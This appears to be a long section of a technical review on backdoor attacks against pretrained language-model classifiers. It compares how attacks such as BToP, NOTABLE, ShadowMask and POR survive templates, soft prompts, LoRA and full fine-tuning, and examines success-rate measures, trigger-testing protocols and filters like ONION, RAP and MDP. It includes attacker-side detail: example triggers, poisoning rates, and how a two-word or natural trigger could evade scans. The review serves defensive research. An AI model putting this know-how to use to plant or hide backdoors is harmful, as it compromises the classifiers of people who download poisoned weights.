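On SST-2, the gap between the two figures never exceeded 1 point with a prompt, even with 512 examples per class. Without a prompt, it fell from 17.4 points to 5.5 as the data increased. A shortage of data therefore can't explain the difference the prompt made. On TREC, however, the gap was larger with the prompt than without it at every training set size, which suggests that a prompt helps only if it suits the task.

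The comparison probably makes head fine-tuning look gentler than it usually is. Malladi and colleagues first trained the new classifier with the rest of the model frozen, while most users start it from random weights. More importantly, a small gap shows that the starting gradients contain enough information to solve the task, but not how much the model changes in training or whether a backdoor would survive.

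### Longer clean training and ShadowMask

If a backdoor survives because data is scarce, enough clean training should remove it. Cao, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran a much longer test of this in *Backdooring Masked Diffusion Language Models*, using an attack called ShadowMask. It targets masked diffusion language models, which learn to write by restoring words that have been replaced with [MASK].

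ShadowMask changes how the attacker hides words in the poisoned examples by putting a trigger, such as "scooted", in place of [MASK]. The model learns to turn the trigger into a sentence the attacker has chosen, and it writes that sentence when the trigger later appears in a prompt.

Cao and colleagues trained a model with 139 million parameters from scratch on Wikipedia text, 2.5 per cent of it poisoned, and the attack succeeded every time. To simulate a user who doesn't know about the backdoor, they then continued training on clean text for 75,000 steps, as long as the original training, and checked the model after 5,000, 10,000, 25,000, 50,000 and 75,000 steps. At 256 passages per step, even the first check came after 1.28 million passages, counting repeats, whereas a typical few-shot sentiment task has 32 examples.

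The paper gives no success rates for these five checks. It concludes only that ShadowMask persists better than ordinary data poisoning, which inserts the trigger and the target sentence into training examples without changing how the model hides words. This comparison doesn't show how much of the backdoor remained. The conclusion would still be true if success had fallen to 40 per cent for ShadowMask and 10 per cent for ordinary poisoning.

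Wang and colleagues later wrote that clean fine-tuning leaves ShadowMask intact, and mentioned the same finding for BadDLM, another attack on these models. Their judgement of ShadowMask is not independent, because five of its six developers were also on Wang's team.

Cao and colleagues also describe a harder test, in which the continued training uses the trigger in place of [MASK] but teaches the model to restore ordinary text, so the loss penalises the attacker's sentence. They give no success rates for this test either. If a backdoor survived it, the lack of triggers in clean data would be hard to accept as the only explanation.

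ShadowMask, BToP and NOTABLE all change what a model predicts at hidden positions, and ordinary clean training doesn't correct the triggered output in any of them. But Cao and colleagues planted ShadowMask's backdoor throughout pretraining, while BToP's attacker adds one by briefly training a finished model. Their clean training also continued the original task of restoring text, whereas training a classifier teaches the model a new task. And ShadowMask succeeds only if the model reproduces the target sentence exactly. BToP needs only a wrong label, so it might keep working after changes that would spoil an exact sentence.

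## How the choice of adaptation method changes the risk

Users can't count on clean training to remove a backdoor, but they do choose the template, the number of examples, which weights to train, and whether to use a prompt at all. A backdoor is most likely to survive if the user freezes the pretrained weights. The other choices can weaken particular attacks, but none reliably makes a poisoned model safe.

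### Hand-written and searched templates

Users can write a template by hand or let software search for wording that gives good accuracy. Mei and colleagues tested BToP and their own attack, NOTABLE, with both kinds of template. They used BERT and trained the classifiers on clean examples, from 5,000 for SST-2 to 10,000 for BoolQ. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

| Task | BToP, hand-written | BToP, searched | NOTABLE, hand-written | NOTABLE, searched |
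|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 98.5 | 86.7 | 100 | 100 |
| Twitter | 93.5 | 76.9 | 100 | 99.8 |
| BoolQ | 80.1 | 15.3 | 91.3 | 92.3 |

BToP did worse with searched templates than with hand-written ones on all three tasks. On BoolQ, its success rate fell close to the 9.3 per cent that a trigger achieves in an unpoisoned BERT. NOTABLE was almost unaffected. Switching from the hand-written template to the searched one reduced the BToP model's clean accuracy on BoolQ only from 65.5 to 65.0 per cent.

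Mei and colleagues think a new template weakens BToP because the attack fixes the whole mask vector, which the template can easily disturb. That is plausible, but they didn't measure the mask vectors, and the weaker results could also come from how they count success. They count only the one wrong answer the attacker wanted, but a BToP trigger's label isn't settled until the user trains the classifier. With a new template, especially one with new label words, the classifier could map the same target vector to "no" instead of "yes". The trigger would then fail the test while still controlling the classifier, and an attacker with six triggers could switch to another. Counting every changed answer would show which explanation is right.

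A searched template is therefore an easy precaution against BToP, though the evidence that it helps is limited. There is no evidence that it helps against NOTABLE.

### Does BToP need the attacker's template?

Mei and colleagues also state that BToP works only if users adopt a template the attacker has specified. If so, most users would face little risk, because they could write their own templates.

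In the original experiments, the attack's success did not appear to depend much on the user's choice of template. Xu and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows nothing about the user's task, and they poisoned the model with plain text that contained no classification template. They then averaged the results on each task over four templates. The reported spread around the average success rate was less than 1 point on five of the six tasks and 3.1 points on IMDB.

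But four templates are a small sample, and these were similar. All were short, the researchers chose the label words by hand, and the trigger always stood between the text and the template. Mei and colleagues instead put the trigger in the middle of the text, which on BoolQ is a whole passage. The greater distance from [MASK] may help explain why BToP reached only 80.1 per cent on BoolQ, even with a hand-written template.

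An attacker can therefore plant BToP without knowing the user's template, but can't be sure it will work equally well with all of them.

### How many examples it takes

BToP's success rate hardly changed with up to 128 training examples per class. In the comparison with NOTABLE, BToP still succeeded 98.5 per cent of the time on SST-2 after training on 5,000 examples with a hand-written template. A user would need much more data than that to have any chance of removing the backdoor by ordinary training.

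The evidence that a backdoor fades with more data comes from POR, which fixes the vector at [CLS]. POR's developers fine-tuned a poisoned BERT on between 1,000 and 512,000 Amazon reviews and measured how many times they had to insert a trigger into a review to change the classifier's answer. Most triggers kept their strength on the smaller training sets but had weakened by 128,000 reviews, and none was still useful at 512,000. Wei and colleagues, citing the same work, put the start of the decline at about 32,000 reviews.

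Few users could reach the upper end of that range. POR's developers found that most classification datasets on Hugging Face had fewer than 100,000 examples. Training for longer on the same examples is no substitute for having more of them. Over 25 passes through one training set, most triggers weakened at first and then levelled off.

Wei and colleagues directly tested whether the effect of more data depends on which weights the user trains. They planted POR in RoBERTa-base and built news-topic classifiers from it with different amounts of data. The attack's success rate fell gradually as the training set grew when they trained all the weights, but stayed high when they trained only soft prompts and left the model's own weights frozen. With 6,000 examples, triggered texts still produced vectors close to the target in the frozen model, but far from it in the fully trained one.

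This is some of the best evidence on the choice of method because the attack, model and task were the same throughout. But it also concerns a backdoor at [CLS], and a backdoor at [MASK] might fade at a different rate. NOTABLE still worked more than 90 per cent of the time after training on 10,000 BoolQ examples, so a few thousand examples are not always enough to remove a backdoor.

### Frozen weights and soft prompts

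Soft-prompt tuning freezes the model's weights, so everything the attacker changed in them remains. The same frozen model often serves several tasks, so a single poisoned download can compromise them all.

Wei and colleagues tested two kinds of soft-prompt tuning on six classification tasks, using the base and large versions of BERT and RoBERTa. They used BToP to attack P-tuning, and NeuBA and POR to attack P-tuning v2, which adds vectors at every layer. They counted an attack as successful if any of six triggers caused a wrong answer.

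BToP's success rate was above 99 per cent in 20 of the 24 tests of P-tuning. In the other four, all on the Enron emails, it ranged from 76.3 to 91.8 per cent. With P-tuning v2, the rate was above 99 per cent in only 19 of 48 tests, and the lowest was 11.1 per cent.

The researchers conclude that P-tuning is more vulnerable, but they changed the attack along with the tuning method. BToP may be a stronger attack than NeuBA and POR, or the vector at [MASK] may be easier to control than the one at [CLS]. Attack success also varied widely by task. Under P-tuning v2, NeuBA succeeded more than 99.9 per cent of the time on news topics with all four models, but only 13.1 to 59.8 per cent on the Enron emails.

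Wei and colleagues reported using P-tuning v2 for the news classifiers in their scanner-evasion test, where BToP succeeded every time with the least spreading of the triggered outputs. However, the clean accuracy of 88 per cent matches their P-tuning results for RoBERTa-base on the same task, whereas their P-tuning v2 classifiers scored 92 to 93 per cent. The test may therefore have used P-tuning, and it remains unclear whether P-tuning v2 offers any protection against BToP.

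A better reason to prefer P-tuning v2 is that it produced more accurate classifiers. With an unpoisoned RoBERTa-large, it reached 83.7 per cent accuracy on BoolQ, compared with 69.5 per cent for P-tuning. On RTE, a balanced task with two classes, P-tuning with BERT-base reached 55.0 per cent, barely better than guessing.

#### A drop in accuracy as a warning sign

BToP sometimes damaged the model noticeably when the weights stayed frozen. On Yelp-5, where the classifier predicts a rating from one to five stars, P-tuning reached 60.8 per cent with a clean RoBERTa-large and 49.9 per cent with a poisoned one. The drop was 5.6 points for RoBERTa-base and about 2 points for each BERT model. In the few-shot tests by Xu and colleagues, which trained all the weights, BToP lowered accuracy by only about 1 point on average. Training all the weights may repair some of the damage to the model's general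 abilities, and soft prompts can't do this as easily.

A user can check for such a drop by adapting a trusted copy of the same model in the same way and comparing the results. A large gap is suspicious, though a careless but honest change to the weights could also cause one. Most of the poisoned models that Wei and colleagues tested were within 1 point of the clean ones, so a small gap doesn't show that a model is clean.

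#### Other attacks on soft prompts

NOTABLE also works with soft prompts. Mei and colleagues compared it with BadPrompt, an attack designed for them, on RoBERTa-large classifiers that they retrained on clean data with P-tuning.

| Task | BadPrompt success | NOTABLE success |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 60.2 | 99.5 |
| Twitter | 65.9 | 99.9 |
| BoolQ | 49.1 | 88.0 |

This test takes BadPrompt outside its intended setting, in which the customer uses a finished classifier unchanged. The lower scores show that retraining weakens the attack, but they don't show that customers who skip retraining are safe. It is also unclear how much the result shows about frozen weights, because some versions of P-tuning train the pretrained weights too.

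Backdoors aimed at a known task can also survive soft-prompt tuning. *Defending Pre-trained Language Models as Few-shot Learners against Backdoor Attacks* tested five such backdoors on SST-2 with 16 examples per class, and their success rates ranged from 92.4 to 100 per cent. The attackers had a considerable advantage because they used the task's full training set to plant the backdoors.

### Adapters and LoRA

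Two other popular methods also freeze the pretrained weights. Adapters are small trainable layers that the user inserts between the existing ones. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) instead learns a correction to each of the weight matrices it is applied to:

$$W' = W + s\,BA$$

Here *W* is the frozen matrix, *s* is a scaling factor, and *B* and *A* are two thin matrices that the user trains. If *W* has 1,024 rows and columns, it contains about a million numbers. With a rank of 8, *B* and *A* together contain only 16,384.

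Kim, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Obliviate*, planted backdoors in RoBERTa-base and then adapted it separately with adapters, LoRA and prefix-tuning, which is related to P-tuning v2. They tested each attack on three tasks with each method. The POR attack succeeded every time in all nine combinations of task and method, and the NeuBA attack succeeded at least 98.3 per cent of the time in each.

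The results for BadPre were less uniform, ranging from 19.4 to 98.4 per cent. It scored about 51 per cent on SST-2 with all three methods, even though its best trigger almost always produced one particular label. The triggers apparently all produced that label, so they could cause errors only in texts from the other class.

Kim and colleagues did not test BToP or NOTABLE, but both attacks would probably survive these adaptation methods too, since the methods leave the poisoned weights in place.

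#### LoRA compared with training all the weights

In *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, Luong and Chen (2026) adapted the same poisoned models both with LoRA and by training all the weights. Their backdoors tied a trigger, either the token "mn" or the sentence "I watched this 3D movie", directly to a label. The attacker didn't have the user's data and planted the backdoor with a substitute, such as IMDB reviews in place of SST-2. Each cell below gives the attack success rate after training all the weights, then the rate after LoRA. CR contains customer reviews, and the CoLA task is to judge whether a sentence is grammatical.

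| Model and trigger | SST-2 | CR | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large, token | 77.6 / 99.7 | 43.2 / 92.6 | 99.6 / 100 |
| BERT-large, sentence | 68.2 / 100 | 27.7 / 84.2 | 100 / 100 |
| RoBERTa-large, token | 13.8 / 99.7 | 46.1 / 99.9 | 99.9 / 100 |
| RoBERTa-large, sentence | 9.4 / 87.1 | 20.3 / 98.8 | 98.3 / 99.8 |

Training all the weights removed much more of the backdoor on the two review tasks, but it was far from reliable. On SST-2, the token trigger still succeeded 77.6 per cent of the time in BERT.

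The CoLA column is harder to interpret because the attacker's target was label 0, which marks a sentence as unacceptable. Inserting "mn" or an unrelated sentence can make good English unacceptable, so a classifier without a backdoor might also choose label 0. Testing the triggers on an unpoisoned model would show how much of the attack's success is due to the backdoor.

Many researchers blame LoRA's weakness on the low rank of its correction, but Luong and Chen argue that the correction is mainly too weak and points in unhelpful directions. For a simple linear classifier, they prove that LoRA overcomes the trigger if the scaling factor *s* exceeds

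$$s^{\star} = \frac{\rho_{\mathrm{bd}}}{\rho_{\mathrm{cl}} - \rho_{\mathrm{tr}}} \cdot \frac{\sigma_{\mathrm{pre}}}{\sigma_{\Delta}}$$

as long as *ρ*<sub>cl</sub> is larger than *ρ*<sub>tr</sub>. The *σ* terms are the most that the pretrained matrix and LoRA's correction can stretch a vector. *ρ*<sub>bd</sub> measures how strongly the trigger pushes the poisoned weights towards the wrong label, *ρ*<sub>cl</sub> how strongly the correction favours the right one, and *ρ*<sub>tr</sub> how much the trigger interferes with the correction.

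Suppose the pretrained matrix can stretch a vector by a factor of 20 and the correction can stretch it by only 0.5. If *ρ*<sub>bd</sub> is 0.4, *ρ*<sub>cl</sub> is 0.5 and *ρ*<sub>tr</sub> is 0.1, the threshold is (0.4 / 0.4) × (20 / 0.5), or 40. However, choosing a large *s* is not a good solution. Scaling up the correction in LLaMA, a larger generative model, eventually made the attack fail, but at a factor of 128 clean accuracy fell too.

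If this explanation is right, choosing a higher rank won't be enough to remove a backdoor. Variants of LoRA gave mixed results. OLoRA cut the token trigger's success rate on SST-2 to 35.1 per cent in BERT, but the sentence trigger still worked every time.

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) shows that an attacker can plant a backdoor in a LoRA adapter by poisoning its training data. Users who download a ready-made adapter therefore have to trust its source as well as the base model's.

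### Classifying without a prompt

NOTABLE's backdoors still work when a user avoids [MASK] by replacing prompts with a conventional classifier on [CLS]. Mei and colleagues planted eight triggers and then applied head fine-tuning, with 5,000 examples for SST-2 and 6,000 each for IMDB and Twitter. All eight succeeded every time on SST-2 and at least 98.5 per cent of the time on IMDB and Twitter.

NOTABLE's training targets only the words predicted at [MASK], so the trigger must also affect the vector at [CLS]. One likely reason is that the same encoder produces the vectors at both positions.

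These results suggest that prompts are not the decisive weakness. Du and colleagues' tests of UOR suggest the same, because the attack scored higher under head fine-tuning than under P-tuning. Prompts may still make some attacks easier, possibly including BToP, because it directly fixes only the mask vector. Xu and colleagues did not test BToP on classifiers without prompts, so it is unclear how much avoiding [MASK] would protect a user.

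### The choices side by side

Someone who has to adapt weights of uncertain origin would do best to train all of them on as much clean data as possible. If the classifier uses a prompt, a template found by search may help a little more. Both steps reduce the risk less than starting from a trusted copy of the model.

| Choice | What speaks for it | What happens to a planted backdoor |
|---|---|---|
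| Searched template | Little or no loss of accuracy | BToP weakens, perhaps only by the measure used; NOTABLE doesn't |
| More examples, training all weights | Usually better accuracy | BToP holds at 128 per class; POR fades with tens or hundreds of thousands of examples |
| P-tuning | Very little to train and store | BToP exceeds 99% success in 20 of 24 tests |
| P-tuning v2 | More accurate than P-tuning in the same study | NeuBA and POR range from 11% to 100%; effect on BToP unclear |
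| LoRA or adapters | Cheap, with one base model for many tasks | POR and NeuBA stay at 98% or more; BToP and NOTABLE untested |
| Head fine-tuning | Doesn't use the output at [MASK] | NOTABLE stays at 98.5% or more; BToP untested |

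## Testing an adapted model and reading attack success rates

Whichever adaptation method users choose, they can test the resulting classifier for backdoors by inserting suspected triggers into texts and counting how often the answer changes. This is more useful than measuring accuracy on ordinary examples, which can be high even when the model has a backdoor. Researchers calculate the rate of changed answers in different ways, so the same trigger can score 50 per cent by one measure and 100 per cent by another.

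### Three measures of success

The loosest measure counts an attack as successful if any of several triggers causes any wrong answer. Xu and colleagues used it for BToP, and Wei and colleagues used a similar rule to test soft prompts. A stricter measure counts only the wrong answers that one trigger causes by itself.

The third measure counts only the label that the attacker wants from a particular trigger. *BITE* (2022), which presents a backdoor attack on text classifiers, defines it in the usual way, as the share of texts from other classes that the classifier assigns to the attacker's label once they contain the trigger. Mei and colleagues also counted only the attacker's label when they tested NOTABLE.

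Suppose a classifier correctly labels 500 positive and 500 negative reviews. Trigger A always makes it output "good", and trigger B always makes it output "bad".

| Measure | Only A available | A and B available |
|---|---|---|
| Any wrong answer, any trigger | 50% | 100% |
| Any wrong answer, one trigger | 50% | 50% for each |
| The attacker's label, one trigger | 100% | 100% for each |

Trigger A works perfectly, but it can't cause an error in a review whose correct label is "good". With four equally common classes, a trigger that always gives the same label would cause errors in 75 per cent of texts.

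The right measure depends on what the attacker wants. A spammer needs one particular label, so the third measure fits best. The first measure suits an attacker who only wants the classifier to fail and can send several versions of a text.

Averages can also hide differences between classes. Wei and colleagues tested POR on a BERT-large classifier for SMS spam and found a success rate of 21.6 per cent over all messages, but 52.4 per cent when they gave the two classes equal weight. Only about 13 per cent of the messages are spam, so these figures imply that the triggers changed the answer for roughly 94 per cent of the spam and 10 per cent of the harmless messages. The attack looks weak from the first figure alone, although it would let nearly all the spam through.

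### More triggers give more chances

Counting an attack as successful if any of several triggers works can raise the success rate even if none is connected to a backdoor. Suppose six harmless words each change 10 per cent of a classifier's answers, independently of one another. The chance that at least one of them changes a given answer is 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47 per cent. If all six words affect the same borderline texts, the figure stays at 10 per cent, and if each affects a different tenth of the texts, it reaches 60 per cent. Readers therefore can't work out each trigger's success rate from the combined figure.

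*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) discusses the same problem in attempts to make chatbots break their rules. Some studies count single attempts and others count the best of several, so their success rates measure different things. The paper compares such mismatches to judging one medical treatment by survival after two years and another by survival after three.

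Reporting only the best trigger can also make an attack look stronger. NeuBA's developers did this and reported success rates above 90 per cent. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2022) retested NeuBA's published BERT model in *A Unified Evaluation of Textual Backdoor Learning*. They averaged over all the triggers for a chosen label and over five training runs, and found success rates of 73.4 per cent on film reviews, 79.8 per cent on hate speech, 2.1 per cent on news topics and 1.0 per cent on spam.

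The gap also has causes other than the measure. Cui and colleagues attribute the low scores to the news task's 108,000 training examples and the spam task's long emails, which averaged 695 words. They also determined each trigger's label by entering it alone, but the UOR experiments showed that a trigger can produce a different label inside a text than it does alone. The test may therefore have counted some working triggers as failures because they produced a different label.

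### Why an unpoisoned control is necessary

On RTE, NOTABLE's trigger appeared to succeed 47.3 per cent of the time in an unpoisoned BERT and 50.4 per cent in an unpoisoned DistilBERT. This is possible because the third measure counts every text from another class that receives the attacker's label, including texts that the classifier would have misclassified even without the trigger.

Ordinary errors could account for the whole attack success rate for BERT. The classifier got 27.7 per cent of RTE examples wrong. RTE has two classes of about equal size, so if 85 per cent of those errors were predictions of the attacker's label, the success rate would be 47 per cent even with a trigger that had no effect.

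Clean accuracy can't replace a control, because it doesn't show which label the model predicts when it is wrong. On BoolQ, the unpoisoned BERT got 34.6 per cent of examples wrong, but the trigger's apparent success rate was only 9.3 per cent.

Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, propose reporting the difference in attack success rate between poisoned and unpoisoned models. They tested BERT on SST-2 with three kinds of trigger: rare words, an unusual sentence structure, and the whole text rewritten in a particular style.

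| Trigger | Unpoisoned model | Poisoned model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 8.9 | 100 | 91.1 |
| Sentence structure | 25.5 | 98.2 | 72.7 |
| Poetic style | 79.5 | 93.4 | 13.9 |

Most of the style attack's apparent success therefore did not depend on a backdoor. Rewriting a review as poetry can make any classifier mislabel it, and Shen, Jiang and colleagues found that the rewriting sometimes changed the review's actual sentiment.

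The difference can be misleading without the two original rates. On RTE, NOTABLE's success rate in BERT was 100 per cent and the control rate was 47.3 per cent. The difference of 52.7 points was the highest possible with that control, and doesn't mean that the backdoor worked only half the time. The proposed formula also doesn't show which rate is higher. When Mei and colleagues froze BERT's encoder during poisoning, the trigger's success rate on IMDB was 4.8 points lower than in an unpoisoned model, but the formula would still score the attack at +4.8.

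Xu and colleagues tested random phrases on an unpoisoned model but did not report how BToP's six triggers perform on one. BToP's attack success rates are so high that this control would probably not change the conclusion, but it would show how many of the successes depended on the backdoor.

### A test protocol

Someone who has a list of possible triggers can test a classifier as follows:

1. Adapt a trusted copy of the same base model in the same way, with the same examples, template, label words and training settings. This is the control.
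2. Insert each suspected trigger into texts that neither model saw in training. Do the same with an equal number of random words of similar length and rarity.
3. Repeat the adaptation with several random seeds and templates, and try the triggers both in the middle of the text and next to the template.
4. Record the results for each trigger and each true class separately, including which label the classifier gave.
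5. Save the mask vector for every text, with and without the trigger.

The control shows what the suspected triggers do without a backdoor, and the random words show whether their effect is unusual. Repeating the test matters because a new seed can change the label that a trigger produces, and a new template can weaken BToP. Averaging over seeds before looking at the labels could hide a trigger that always gives "good" in one run and always "bad" in the next.

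With 100 texts in each class, the margin of error for a single rate is at most about 10 percentage points. If the tester doesn't know which label a trigger should produce, they should use some of the texts to find out and the rest to measure the success rate. Using the same texts for both would favour triggers that did well by chance.

Mask vectors can reveal a backdoor that doesn't show in the labels. If a trigger produces "good" and the tester tries it only on positive reviews, the labels stay the same, but the mask vectors for different reviews become nearly identical. Wei and colleagues compared output vectors with the target vectors in classifiers built on frozen weights. In most cases, more than 90 per cent of the numbers in a triggered output had the same sign as in the target vector, compared with less than 70 per cent for ordinary texts. NOTABLE may produce looser clusters of mask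 vectors, so the tester should also save the model's most likely words for [MASK].

### What a tester can establish without knowing the trigger

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives a formula for how much a clean test result should change someone's mind. Let *q*₁ be the chance that one trial causes a failure if the model has a particular fault, and *q*₀ the chance if it doesn't. After *n* independent trials without a failure, the odds that the fault is present change by a factor of

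$$\left(\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right)^n$$

Suppose a tester suspects that "cf" is a trigger. Adding it to a text would change the model's answer 95 per cent of the time if it is a trigger, and 10 per cent of the time if it isn't. One text whose answer doesn't change multiplies the odds that "cf" is a trigger by 0.05 / 0.9, or about 0.06, so a few such texts are strong evidence that it isn't one.

If the tester uses only texts without the trigger, *q*₁ and *q*₀ are the same and the factor is 1, however many texts the tester tries. The same is true if the tester tries a list of suspected words that doesn't include the trigger or anything else that activates the backdoor.

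A successful trigger is stronger evidence of a backdoor when an unpoisoned model would rarely give the attacker's label. With the trigger "cf" in an SST-2 sentence, BERT is about nine times as likely to give that label if it has NOTABLE's backdoor, because the success rates are 100 per cent with the backdoor and 11.2 per cent without it. For an RTE example, DistilBERT is only about twice as likely to do so. A tester who can choose the task should therefore pick one that the unpoisoned model does well.

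Testing triggers from published attacks takes little effort, and several of those attacks use "cf" and "mn", but an attacker can easily choose other words. Testing random words is unlikely to help either. RoBERTa's vocabulary has 50,265 tokens, so if six of them are triggers, a random sample of 1,000 has only about an 11 per cent chance of including at least one.

A tester who doesn't know the trigger can try rare tokens. If one makes the model give almost every text the same label, makes the mask vectors more similar and has no such effect on the control, the downloaded weights very probably contain a backdoor. If no token does this, the tester has ruled out only the triggers, positions and templates they tried.

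### Trying every token

A tester can try every token in RoBERTa's vocabulary. Testing each of the 50,265 tokens in 20 sentences takes 1,005,300 forward passes, or runs of the model on a single text. At an assumed 500 short sentences a second, this would take about 34 minutes. Testing the control as well would double the time, and longer texts would increase it further.

Twenty sentences, ten from each of two classes, are enough to find a strong trigger if the tester counts the changed answers in each class separately. Suppose a harmless token has a 10 per cent chance of changing each answer, and the tester flags any token that changes at least eight of the ten answers in either class. If the changes are independent, the tester should expect about 0.04 false alarms across the whole vocabulary. A real trigger that works on 90 per cent of texts in a class would be flagged about 93 per cent of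 the time.

Words that are real evidence for a class, such as "magnificent", will cause more false alarms than this, but they should have about the same effect in the control. A tester can also run the search on the downloaded weights before adapting them, looking for tokens that produce nearly identical mask vectors.

Some triggers would escape this search:

- **Words that the model splits into several tokens, and phrases.** Testing every pair of RoBERTa's tokens on 20 sentences would take about 50 billion forward passes, or more than three years at the same speed.
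- **Combinations of words.** Some attacks train the model to respond only when several words appear together, so none of them works alone.
- **Sentence structure and style.** These triggers depend on how the whole text is written, and may not require any particular word.
- **Wording in the template.** TARGET's emphatic words may have no effect when the tester inserts them into the text instead.

A single-token search would probably find BToP's original triggers in RoBERTa, since each is one token. An attacker who expects the search can avoid it by choosing a two-word trigger. Scanners that search for abnormal outputs can detect some longer triggers with much less computation.

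### Shared benchmarks

A shared benchmark would let researchers compare attacks using the same data, measures and controls. The most relevant is OpenBackdoor, an open-source toolkit that Cui and colleagues released with their study. It includes five defences and 12 attacks, with triggers based on rare words, word combinations, sentence structure and style. It also measures how much a trigger changes a text's meaning, which helps distinguish a backdoor from a misleading edit.

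Cui and colleagues tested NeuBA and POR with ordinary fine-tuning and left prompt-based classifiers to future work. Their 12 attacks do not include BToP or NOTABLE. A newer benchmark, *BackdoorLLM*, covers models that generate text. There appears to be no shared benchmark for backdoors in classifiers that answer at [MASK], so readers have to check how different studies counted success before comparing their figures.

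## Filtering inputs and repairing the model

A user who suspects a backdoor but can't replace the model can filter its inputs, to catch texts that contain a trigger before anyone acts on the classifier's answer, or repair its weights so that the trigger stops working. For backdoors at [MASK], the evidence for filtering is stronger. A filter given the attacker's target vectors in advance cut BToP's success rate to below 2 per cent in 23 of 24 tests. Most repair methods appear to have no published tests on BToP or NOTABLE.

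### Removing words that don't fit

ONION, a filter from 2021, looks for words that make a text less natural. It uses GPT-2, an older generative model, to calculate the text's perplexity, which is high when the words are hard to predict from the ones before them:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

The filter deletes each word in turn and recalculates the text's perplexity. If deleting a word lowers the perplexity by more than a set amount, the filter removes that word before passing the text to the classifier.

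If GPT-2 gives each word of a ten-word sentence a probability of 0.1, the sentence's perplexity is 10. If an attacker adds the trigger "cf", with a probability of 0.00001, and the other probabilities stay the same, the perplexity rises to 23, which is easy to notice. In a 200-word review, the same trigger raises it only from 10 to 10.5.

Xu and colleagues tested BToP against a simpler version of the filter that removes every word whose deletion lowers the perplexity at all, so the user needs no extra data to choose a threshold. BToP still succeeded 87.9 per cent of the time on hate speech and 79.7 per cent on SST, down from nearly 100 per cent on both. The filter also removed useful words, which lowered clean accuracy by 5.0 points on hate speech and 2.5 on SST. The filter worked much better against accidental triggers. On SST, it cut the success rate of the best five-token phrases from 62.6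 to 14.4 per cent, perhaps because removing one or two words is enough to stop a phrase from working.

These figures may understate how often the filter removed a particular BToP trigger, because an attack counted as successful if any of six triggers worked. If the filter removed each trigger 70 per cent of the time, independently of the others, at least one would remain in 88 per cent of texts (1 − 0.7⁶).

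The result also depends on the task. Wei and colleagues applied the same simplified filter to a RoBERTa-base classifier built with soft prompts for RTE, on weights they had poisoned with BToP. The attack's success rate fell from 100 to 35.7 per cent.

Mei and colleagues tested two filters, ONION and RAP, against NOTABLE. They tried many thresholds for each filter and reported the lowest attack success rate. A real user, who doesn't know the trigger, couldn't choose the threshold this way, so these are best-case results for the filters.

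| Filter | SST-2 | IMDB | Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| ONION | 29.7 | 100 | 91.5 |
| RAP | 98.8 | 90.8 | 89.5 |

ONION helped only on SST-2, which consists of short, fluent sentences. Mei and colleagues explain that IMDB reviews are too long for one word to change the perplexity much, and that tweets already contain many nonsense words. An attacker could also choose a trigger that reads naturally, which would leave ONION with little to detect on any task.

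### Adding a word to test the answer

RAP adds a word to the text instead of removing one. The defender first trains the embedding of a rare word, such as "mb", so that adding it to an ordinary text makes the classifier noticeably less confident in one class. If a trigger is already forcing that class, adding "mb" should make little difference, so RAP flags texts for which the confidence hardly changes.

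RAP caught few of NOTABLE's triggered texts. Mei and colleagues suggest that this is because the output at [MASK] is spread over the whole vocabulary, so an added word shifts the probabilities less in triggered texts. But RAP flags texts with small shifts, so this alone should make triggered texts easier to catch. The explanation works only if the shifts in clean texts also shrink, so that the two kinds of text look alike. Mei and colleagues don't report the size of the shifts in either kind of text.

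### Hiding words at random

MDP (masking-differential prompting), from *Defending Pre-trained Language Models as Few-shot Learners against Backdoor Attacks*, is a filter for classifiers that have only a handful of labelled examples. It relies on the trigger having more influence than any other word. Hiding an ordinary word should change the model's output only slightly, while hiding the trigger should change it a great deal. The filter works as follows:

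1. It runs the user's few labelled examples through the classifier and saves the probability of every vocabulary word at [MASK] for each one. These saved distributions serve as reference points.
2. It does the same for a new text and measures how far the resulting distribution is from each reference point.
3. It replaces random words in the new text with [MASK] and measures the distances again.
4. It checks whether the reference points are still in the same order, from nearest to farthest.
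5. It repeats the last two steps with different words hidden, 50 times in all, and flags the text if the results vary too much.

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(k \,\Vert\, a) = \sum_{w \in V} k_w \log \frac{k_w}{a_w}$$

Here *k* is the distribution for the new text and *a* is the one for a reference example. MDP compares the orderings with the Kendall rank coefficient, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones.

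Suppose three reference points are at distances of 1.0, 2.0 and 3.0 from a triggered text. Hiding an ordinary word changes the distances to 1.1, 1.9 and 3.2, so the order stays the same and the coefficient is 1. Hiding the trigger changes them to 3.0, 2.1 and 0.9, so the order reverses and the coefficient is −1. If the order reverses in 10 of the 50 trials and stays the same in the rest, the coefficients have a standard deviation of 0.8. The standard deviation is zero for a clean text whose order never changes.

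The user sets the threshold so that the filter flags about 5 per cent of the clean training examples. They can also train the prompt to give similar outputs whether or not some words in a clean example are hidden, which makes triggered texts stand out more.

MDP's developers compared it with three older filters on RoBERTa-large, using five attacks on each of five datasets and 16 examples per class. One of the older filters, STRIP, swaps some of a text's words for words from other texts and flags the text if the model's answer stays the same. The table gives the lowest and highest percentages of triggered texts that each filter missed in the 25 tests.

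| Filter | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| STRIP | 60.0 | 99.2 |
| RAP | 18.6 | 93.1 |
| ONION | 4.1 | 80.6 |
| MDP | 0 | 10.9 |

MDP was the most consistent filter, although ONION missed fewer triggered texts than MDP did in three of the 25 tests. The older filters had to estimate thresholds or word frequencies, or train an embedding, from very little data, which probably made their results worse.

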